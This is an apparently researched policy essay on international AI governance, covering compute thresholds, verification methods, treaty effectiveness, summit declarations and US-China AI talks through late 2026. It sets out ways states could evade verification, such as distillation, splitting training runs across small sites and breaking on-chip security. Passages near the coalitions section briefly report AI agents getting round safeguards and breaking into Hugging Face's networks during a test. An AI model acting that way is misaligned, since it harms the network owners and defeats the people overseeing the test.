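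10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 8,000 chips for a year. The 29,000 chips, with their servers and cooling, need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use.

An inspector could see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines from outside. If allowed in, she could count the chips and look at the cables that connect them, but she could not see whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Power use offers a clue, but Harack and colleagues warn that it is very hard to classify computing work reliably even when nobody is hiding anything. An inspector who came once a year could also miss a 100-day training run completely.

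### How a threshold wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in three years, or 1,800 if chips had also doubled in speed.

Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. If this took 1% of the original computation, 290 chips could do it in 100 days. Someone must train the large model first, but that could be a company in another country. Reasoning models create another gap, because they do more of their computation while answering a question, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

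A developer can also spread the training over many sites. The 29,000 chips, in groups of 750, would fill 39 data centres, each drawing about one megawatt and much easier to overlook than a single large site. Harack and colleagues did not measure how much efficiency this would lose, but assume as a precaution that the loss will be small.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller users, and the best gaming chips are already nearly as capable as specialised ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no rule of this kind is likely to hold back a given capability indefinitely. It presents verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads.

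### The proposed layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, break verification into four questions. Did the declared computations happen as described? Did they follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Are there any hidden data centres? A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so excellent answers to three are little use without a good answer to the fourth.

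They propose six layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices on the network, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions. Chip tracking and site inspections would support these layers. The table shows how far each method had come by July 2025, when both reports appeared.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Did it exist in mid-2025? |
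|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Nobody has diverted a large number of chips | Where chips are, including military ones | Export records, but no complete register |
| Site inspection | The declared chips are in place | The site's layout and security | For nuclear plants; not under any AI treaty |
| Records of workloads | What the chips computed | Models, data and code, unless a neutral site checks them | Early methods, with known ways to fake results |
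| On-chip features | Exactly what a chip ran | Little, unless someone breaks the security | On some chips, but probably breakable |
| Network devices and sensors | No large undeclared computation took place | Data traffic and power use | Needed development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Anything else they reveal | Established in other fields and quick to start |
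| National intelligence | Large sites and some secret programmes | Nothing that the country agrees to show | Yes |

Inspectors would account for chips by picking a random sample from a register and confirming that each chip was where its owner had declared, at any stage from manufacture to disposal. Suppose a country had declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them. A sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, so inspectors would not need to check them all.

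This only works if nobody can fake a chip's identity. It also misses chips from a secret factory and is hard to apply to the millions already sold. Armed forces may refuse to disclose where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest research into monitored data centres in containers, which an army could move to secret locations.

Site inspections can borrow from nuclear practice. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) one by one. The agency checks the design of a nuclear plant during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes, and installs cameras that show signs of tampering. In nuclear arms control, officials of the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visit. Harack and colleagues add that governments should build AI data centres away from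 military equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see it by accident.

A developer would keep records of the code, the data and intermediate versions of each model. It would give inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if someone changes them. Inspectors would pick parts of the training at random. A neutral data centre, which both governments had built and guarded together, would repeat those parts and compare the results. It would release only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

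The neutral data centre is the most direct answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem, because it would let governments prove compliance without exposing secrets. But it was still a plan in 2025, and each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the building or the tests. Repeating the declared work also wouldn't show whether the same chips had done other work. Sensors could compare a site's power use with what the declared work should need, but at a site with 300,000 chips, a 10% error would be enough to hide the whole 10²⁶ run.

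Security features **on the chips** would be more precise. Each chip would electronically sign a record of what it ran, and chip designers including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Harack and colleagues think the features could be rolled out quickly because some leading chips already have them.

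Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers to break these features. Their caution is convincing, because the attacker could be a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, defeated an Intel security module with a high security certification. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A stronger version would make chips stop working unless they received regular permission. But whoever gave the permission could then shut down a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

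Separate **network devices** avoid some of these weaknesses. They would record random samples of the data passing between chips. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together or take some apart to look for spying equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them after as little as several months of concentrated work, though they admit the cost and difficulty are uncertain. Baker and colleagues note that a device that monitors all the traffic would require changes to hardware that manufacturers keep secret, and that a precise system might need millions of devices.

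The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With a hand-picked team of 20, that chance would fall to 18%. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and an agreed list of questions would limit what other information the employees revealed. These methods become weaker as AI does more of the research. A project in recursive self-improvement could need very few people, although some would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

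National intelligence agencies already watch other countries without their permission, through satellites, intercepted messages and spies. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. But a satellite may miss a data centre that is underground or looks like something else, and its images cannot show what the chips inside are computing. An agency may also be unable to show others its evidence without revealing how it got it. Smaller countries would have to trust a larger one's verdict.

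Both reports conclude that a workable system is possible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both. Neither team tested a complete system. Funding was also scarce. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware.

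### Missile inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Shultz defended, shows how inspectors can check a factory without learning how its products work. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to make a permitted one, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar.

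From 1988, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory and watched its gates. They could examine any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and later used an X-ray machine on railway cars, but they could not enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah. The Americans could therefore check whether a banned SS-20 was leaving without learning most of what the Soviet engineers knew about the SS-25.

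Network devices and the neutral data centre would apply the same principle by checking what crosses a boundary without giving inspectors the model. But a model is easier to smuggle out than a missile because someone can send it through a cable. The treaty was also easier to check because it banned a whole class of missile, so a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. To check a limit on computation, inspectors would have to add up the work of thousands of chips, most of it legal.

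Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile and, after years of objecting, left the treaty in 2019. Russia kept the missile even though the United States had detected the violation, which supports the National Institute for Public Policy's warning.

### Which requests could governments check now?

**Incident reports** need the least verification. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 can be useful without inspectors. Neither side can tell whether the other has reported everything, but an incomplete list of incidents is still better than none.

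Governments can also start **sharing test methods** now. Each can run the same test on an open model and compare the results. With closed models, outsiders depend on the developer for access. Evaluators who work inside a company can see more, but a foreign government would have to trust them. Nobody can yet prove to a distrustful rival that the tested model is the one the company uses.

**Red lines** vary greatly in how easy they are to check. Baker and colleagues' methods apply to rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. They don't cover a ban on systems that improve themselves "without explicit human authorisation", because the computation looks the same whether or not a manager approved it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be at least as hard to check, since the evidence would be inside military command systems. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules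 for AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort.

They are much more hopeful about **pacing**. Compliance with rules for computations in data centres can't be verified today, but they judge that five years of work could make this possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for developing this technology and presents it as the kind of tool the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for. In the meantime, intelligence agencies can detect the construction of very large data centres, so a limit on new sites would be easier to check than a limit on research. Neither method would detect small experiments that make algorithms more efficient.

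A **prohibition on superintelligence** would need all of this and would have to last much longer. Governments could begin by checking for the largest training runs, but as algorithms improved, a secret project would need fewer chips. To keep the ban verifiable, governments would eventually have to restrict chip production, and perhaps research into more efficient algorithms.

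## Do declarations and treaties change what states do?

A government can comply fully with an agreement without changing its behaviour if the agreement requires only what the government already planned to do. Many treaties seem to have had similarly little effect. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the statistical research and concluded that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Most international agreements on AI are weaker still because they are declarations that no court enforces.

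### What treaties have achieved

Steven Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty. Hoffman told the science magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

One study might measure child labour and another the volume of trade, so the team put all the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, which expresses how far a result departs from what chance alone would produce. But a Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it is a poor guide to how much a treaty achieved.

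*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It reports no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with one of the largest reductions in child labour, although its subject is trade.

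Outside trade and finance, the only feature under the negotiators' control that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion from a treaty's governing body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The researchers had announced in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by field and by enforcement, so they did not pick these comparisons after seeing the results.

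This is discouraging for AI, since nearly all of the experts' milder requests are for transparency and oversight. Incident reports could still be useful even if they didn't change the sender's behaviour.

Poirier and Hoffman also found measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization, but none for those from UN agencies. Effects seemed to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations. They were also larger when measured at signing than after ratification, which suggests that contact between officials matters as well as the legal text.

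These averages need careful interpretation. Governments tend to write treaties about their hardest problems, and a finding of "no measurable effect" may just mean that researchers couldn't measure one. No study can observe, for example, how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as the 1987 missile treaty, so it offers little evidence about a deal between the United States and China.

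### Why broad agreements are often shallow

The economist Scott Barrett offered an explanation for such disappointing results in a 1994 paper on environmental agreements that no outside authority can enforce. In a simple version of his model, each of ten countries can take a measure that costs it 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all ten take it, each gains 20 (30 in benefits minus the cost of 10). But no country will act alone, because it would pay 10 to get 3.

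An agreement is worthwhile for its members once there are four of them, since each then gets a benefit of 12 at a cost of 10. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would no longer cover their costs and would stop too, so the country that left would get nothing. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 12 for free by staying out and would net only 5 by joining. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the ten countries together gain 80 out of a possible 200.

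If the benefit is only 1.05, nine members could not cover their costs. Each country therefore knows that the agreement would fail without it, so all ten join, but each gains just 0.5. In Barrett's terms, countries can have a narrow, deep agreement or a broad, shallow one. In later work he added that negotiators who insist on every country joining can achieve this by asking less of each.

Limiting frontier AI is easier than limiting pollution in one respect, because very few countries build frontier models. A deep agreement among two or three of them might be enough, but those two or three have to take part, however many other countries sign.

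Barrett saw a solution in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining, and eventually every UN member ratified it. The example fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement. It also shows that at least one environmental treaty was a great success, which their average for such treaties does not reveal.

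### How promises without legal force can work

Diplomats use the term soft law for declarations, codes and commitments that state expectations without legal force. Governments can agree on them in weeks, and no parliament has to ratify them. They can also give officials a common vocabulary, which matters because two governments that define a "serious incident" differently cannot compare their reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined "AI system" for its voluntary principles, and the EU later based the definition in its AI Act on that one.

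Soft law can also affect reputations. If a minister promises to publish test results by June, journalists and political opponents can ask in July whether it was done. This works only if the promise is specific enough for others to tell whether it was kept, unlike "we will strengthen transparency".

Finally, a voluntary rule may later become law. In the Hiroshima code of 2023, the G7 governments asked developers of advanced AI to share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities. The EU and California now require incident reports by law. The EU was already drafting its AI Act when the code was published, so the code may not have led to these laws, but companies that had accepted the principle were in a weaker position to oppose a legal requirement.

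*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) proposes cybersecurity diplomacy as a model. The best-known soft law in that field is the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Macron launched in 2018. The Paris Call has not stopped states from hacking each other, but because it is open, countries can at least join later, under a friendlier government. The United States stayed out under Trump and joined under Biden in 2021.

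### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have met at four large AI summits since 2023, and the two leading powers have moved in and out of the declarations.

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10, and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Did not sign | Signed |
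| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed |

The first declaration gave the strongest warning. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home and meet again. They largely kept these promises. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, and scientists began an international report. But the promises were easy to keep because none of them required a government to limit anything.

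In Seoul the leaders added a statement on cooperation in safety science, which led to a network of safety institutes. Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) includes the full statement. Companies also made promises, and ministers took on the more demanding task of helping to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to start turning these into an international standard at the next summit. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge of that summit, wanted it to produce "concrete actions" instead of more voluntary commitments.

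The final statement of the 2025 Paris AI summit, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, set no risk thresholds. Its signatories see a need for "global reflection" on several subjects, including safety, innovation, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) had printed a draft in advance. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained there that the draft said "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI.

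Britain and the United States had quite different reasons for refusing to sign. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. Vice President JD Vance gave no formal explanation, but he warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, as Europe 1's *61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»* reports. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, described "deep fractures" and a turn from caution to boosterism.

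Reports also disagree on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58, and Europe 1 gives 61. The numbered list in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* probably explains the difference, because entries 1 to 58 are countries and entries 59 to 61 are UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission.

Both powers rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit. The 86 signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but listed only voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). Trump's science adviser, who rejected global governance at the same summit, evidently saw nothing in the declaration that would restrict the United States.

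The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the warnings became milder, as one would expect from Barrett's work. The larger group is probably not the only cause, because hosts have a good deal of control over the agenda, and France and India wanted their summits to attract investment and spread access to AI. At Bletchley, the United States and China were both willing to sign a blunt warning that carried no obligations.

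### A binding treaty and a talking shop

The only binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden were among the first to sign. Parties to the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer people a remedy when it does not.

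The convention has little bearing on the race. It excludes national security and lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it still had fewer than five in autumn 2025. Even in force, it would be a human rights treaty that relies on reports and meetings, the kind that did badly in Hoffman and colleagues' analysis.

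The UN chose a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, instead of a treaty, and first held it in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had created it to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, so delegates could not have adopted rules there. In his speech, which the United Nations published, António Guterres put safety first among four priorities and asked countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

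One result of the first Dialogue was a coalition of states and UN agencies to protect children, described in 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Another was wider participation. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI before. These countries build no frontier models, but a global rule would need their votes, data centres and customs officers. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

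### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly that September, 135 leaders had spoken about concerns over AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The hosts issued a Call to Action, which mainly proposes the multilateral framework for managing AI risks that Guterres wants within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, tried to lower expectations, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, with tests and terms similar enough for one government to understand another's results. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)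 reports that Guterres also wants countries to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, as airlines do.

Much of the day was about countries that cannot test a model at all. Gill said rich countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Participants suggested that countries in the same region share a pool of AI chips. Guterres has also proposed a fund to build up AI skills and equipment, with a first target of about three billion dollars, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* points out that the declaration names no donors.

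Mottley, when asked, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She would make the switch a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from an agent attacking from elsewhere.

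Nobody negotiated a text for governments to sign. The United States had planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either country. The organisers kept military AI off the agenda, and separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had just been extended to 2028 without a result.

The follow-up is also uncertain because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, he told reporters he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI.

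### Coalitions without Washington and Beijing

Other governments have stopped waiting for the two leading powers. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, since two were Finnish, though some reports counted 22 countries. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. Support extends well beyond Europe, with signatories including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

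The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory tests before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which the leaders do not specify.

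The first demand, for tests before deployment, would not have prevented the incident the leaders allude to unless it also covered how companies contain a model during testing. They refer to AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and broken into real networks, obviously meaning the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's agents did that during a test, before any release.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Washington and Moscow both backed the nuclear agency, largely because it would check that other countries were not building bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs, and inspectors visit those countries only where the governments have offered access. An agency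 for frontier AI would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, so they would not have the same reason to back it.

Macron's Paris Call for AI Security followed on 9 November, after about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers had met in Paris and online. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives its contents from the French presidency's statement:

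- **Everyone** will work towards a common framework for judging the risks of advanced models, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Results that are not sensitive will go into a public collection in a standard format.
- **Developers** will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down.
- **Governments** will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

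These promises are more specific than those of earlier summits, and companies and governments made them in the same document. The whistleblower channels could also help with verification. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French statement has no timetable or sanctions.

The number of signatories depends on the date. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed for their countries on the day, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*, though Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different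 ways. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November. Three days later Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders" had signed. The call had stayed open, so all of these figures may be right.

### What leverage do the coalitions have?

Macron told the same audience that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. Tying commitments to trade worked in protecting the ozone layer, but most AI declarations don't do it.

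The two-state example gives a rough idea of how large the market would have to be. When a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a state expects 52 from racing alone and 42.5 from mutual restraint. If other countries closed their markets to companies from a state that raced, and this lowered the value of winning from 100 to 86, racing alone would be worth about 42 (0.8 × 0.9 × 86 − 20), slightly less than mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game. So a coalition that controlled about 14% of the prize could remove the incentive to race alone without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous.

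The real share would need to be larger, because much of the prize is military and foreign customers can't withhold that part. If half of the prize were commercial, the coalition would have to control more than a quarter of that half. Together, the EU and the other signatories of the two calls might well control that much. The plan is weakest in requiring each of them to carry out the threat, because a government that bans the best models hurts its own companies first. The Trump administration has already threatened import restrictions against countries that help China get round its chip controls, and it could easily respond to a market ban with the same threat.

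*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, gives further reasons to doubt that declarations and treaties change what states do. Middle powers have so far cared more about getting access to AI than about strict rules. The "Brussels effect", by which other countries and companies adopt European standards in order to sell in Europe, has not yet appeared in AI. Public budgets are also small compared with private ones. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million over two years for its safety institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues reckon is less than the large private laboratories spend in a week.

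OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have already signed the Paris Call, so if signing is enough to meet Macron's condition, they can go on selling exactly as before. The condition becomes a real constraint only if the signatories define the evaluation that models have to pass and exclude those that fail.

The Netherlands, which signed both calls, could also act through ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Limiting sales of these machines could slow AI development everywhere, whereas closing a market only makes it less profitable. But the machines contain American technology, which gives the US government a say over their sale, and the Dutch government has so far restricted sales to China largely because the United States urged it to. It seems very unlikely to use the same power against the United States.

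AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments are overlooking the leverage they have. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could apply their existing laws against hacking now and hold developers liable. He believes fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. He has a good point about speed, since the European Commission can already take a dangerous model off the market without a new agreement. But prosecutors can only act against harm that has happened or that a law forbids, and no law forbids a company from automating its own research.

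The coalitions may achieve more by preparing common rules than by making threats. If 30 countries accept the same safety test, a company has to pass it only once, which is a reason to cooperate even without a penalty. Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both leading powers. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main concern when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy the same year, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports.

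### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will ever be enough. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. They argue that governments will move quickly only when a disaster has made doing nothing worse for them than cooperating. A visible shock can weaken those who usually block change, and it concentrates authority for a while, but the opportunity passes when attention moves on.

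Chernobyl is their model case. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and in September governments adopted a binding convention to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The disaster made them willing to act, and they could act quickly because they based the text on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up the year before. COVID-19 did far more damage, but the member states of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and even then they postponed its most disputed part, on sharing samples of viruses and the resulting vaccines.

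The paper came out in March 2026, four months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so we can compare its thesis with what governments did next. Norway and Finland cited such incidents in their call. In September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, and American companies accepted a voluntary code at the White House. The Paris Call and Bridgetown followed in November. By December, about as much time had passed since the break-in as the Chernobyl convention had taken after that accident, and there was no binding international rule on frontier AI.

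Some of this activity would have happened without the break-in. Macron was already calling for stronger international regulation at the G7 summit in June, according to dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026), and the Paris meeting continued those talks. The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began in August because the AI Act had set that date in 2024. The Trump administration kept rejecting global governance and tightened its chip controls. The incident seems to have made governments talk sooner and more often, but it did not change what the two leading powers were willing to sign.

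Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that this was not yet a crisis in their sense, because nobody died and the known damage was limited to companies. They say four things decide whether a shock leads to good rules: how people describe the event, whether someone has accepted authority to respond, whether institutions for cooperation already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. In the summer of 2026 the US government could treat the break-in as a problem for American companies, no international body had the authority to investigate it, and the rivalry over chips continued.

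The thesis would be impossible to refute if its defenders could dismiss every incident that fails to produce a treaty as too small. COVID-19 is a harder case for it because that shock was clearly large. The argument for preparation is stronger. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft modular treaties in advance, agree on red lines, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up back-channels between rivals. The framework that Guterres asked for could serve as such a draft if governments write it by November 2027.

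A crisis could also make coordination harder. If an AI system built in China crippled American hospitals, many people in Washington would see it as an attack, whatever the cause, and call for faster AI development and tighter chip controls. Chinese officials would probably react the same way to a disaster that began in an American data centre. In either case, the two governments would have to establish quickly what had happened and believe each other's account.

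## What can the United States and China agree on while they compete?

The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for explaining AI incidents to each other. It is one of several modest AI agreements they have made since 2024. Most concern dangers both countries want to avoid, and the two governments often describe the agreements differently.

### From Geneva to Washington

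The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about restrictions on their technology, and no second round followed. But that November, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, because neither country was known to be planning otherwise and neither had to let anyone check that it was complying. It may still be useful if a general in either country one day argues that only a machine could respond fast enough.

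Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compared the two sides' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasised deals while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. Both accounts described a relationship of "strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases this stability on "fairness and reciprocity", whereas a Chinese list from September puts "respect" first. Chinese diplomats often use that word to mean that other countries should not challenge China's political system or its claim to Taiwan.

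US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

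### One agreement in two versions

The White House called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, so a meeting in October would have fit only the American timing. The two texts are otherwise close. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither text defines an incident.

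The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not confirmed this. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term.

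The name "SI incident" could exclude a break-in by today's AI agents, which is one of the events officials are most likely to need the channel for. Researchers use "SI" only for AI far more capable than today's.

At the start of the talks, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed diplomacy but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What did Shenzhen settle?

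Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Pre-release tests could miss systems that a company uses only internally.

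Six days later the United States tightened its chip controls, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The evidence is much stronger for some points of agreement than for others.

| Reported result | Where it comes from | Does a published joint text include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war must never be fought, and the powers will discuss nuclear risks | Declaration with Russia | Yes |
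| The two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control | China's account of what Xi said | No |
| The two countries should cooperate on "super intelligence" | China's account of what Trump said | No |
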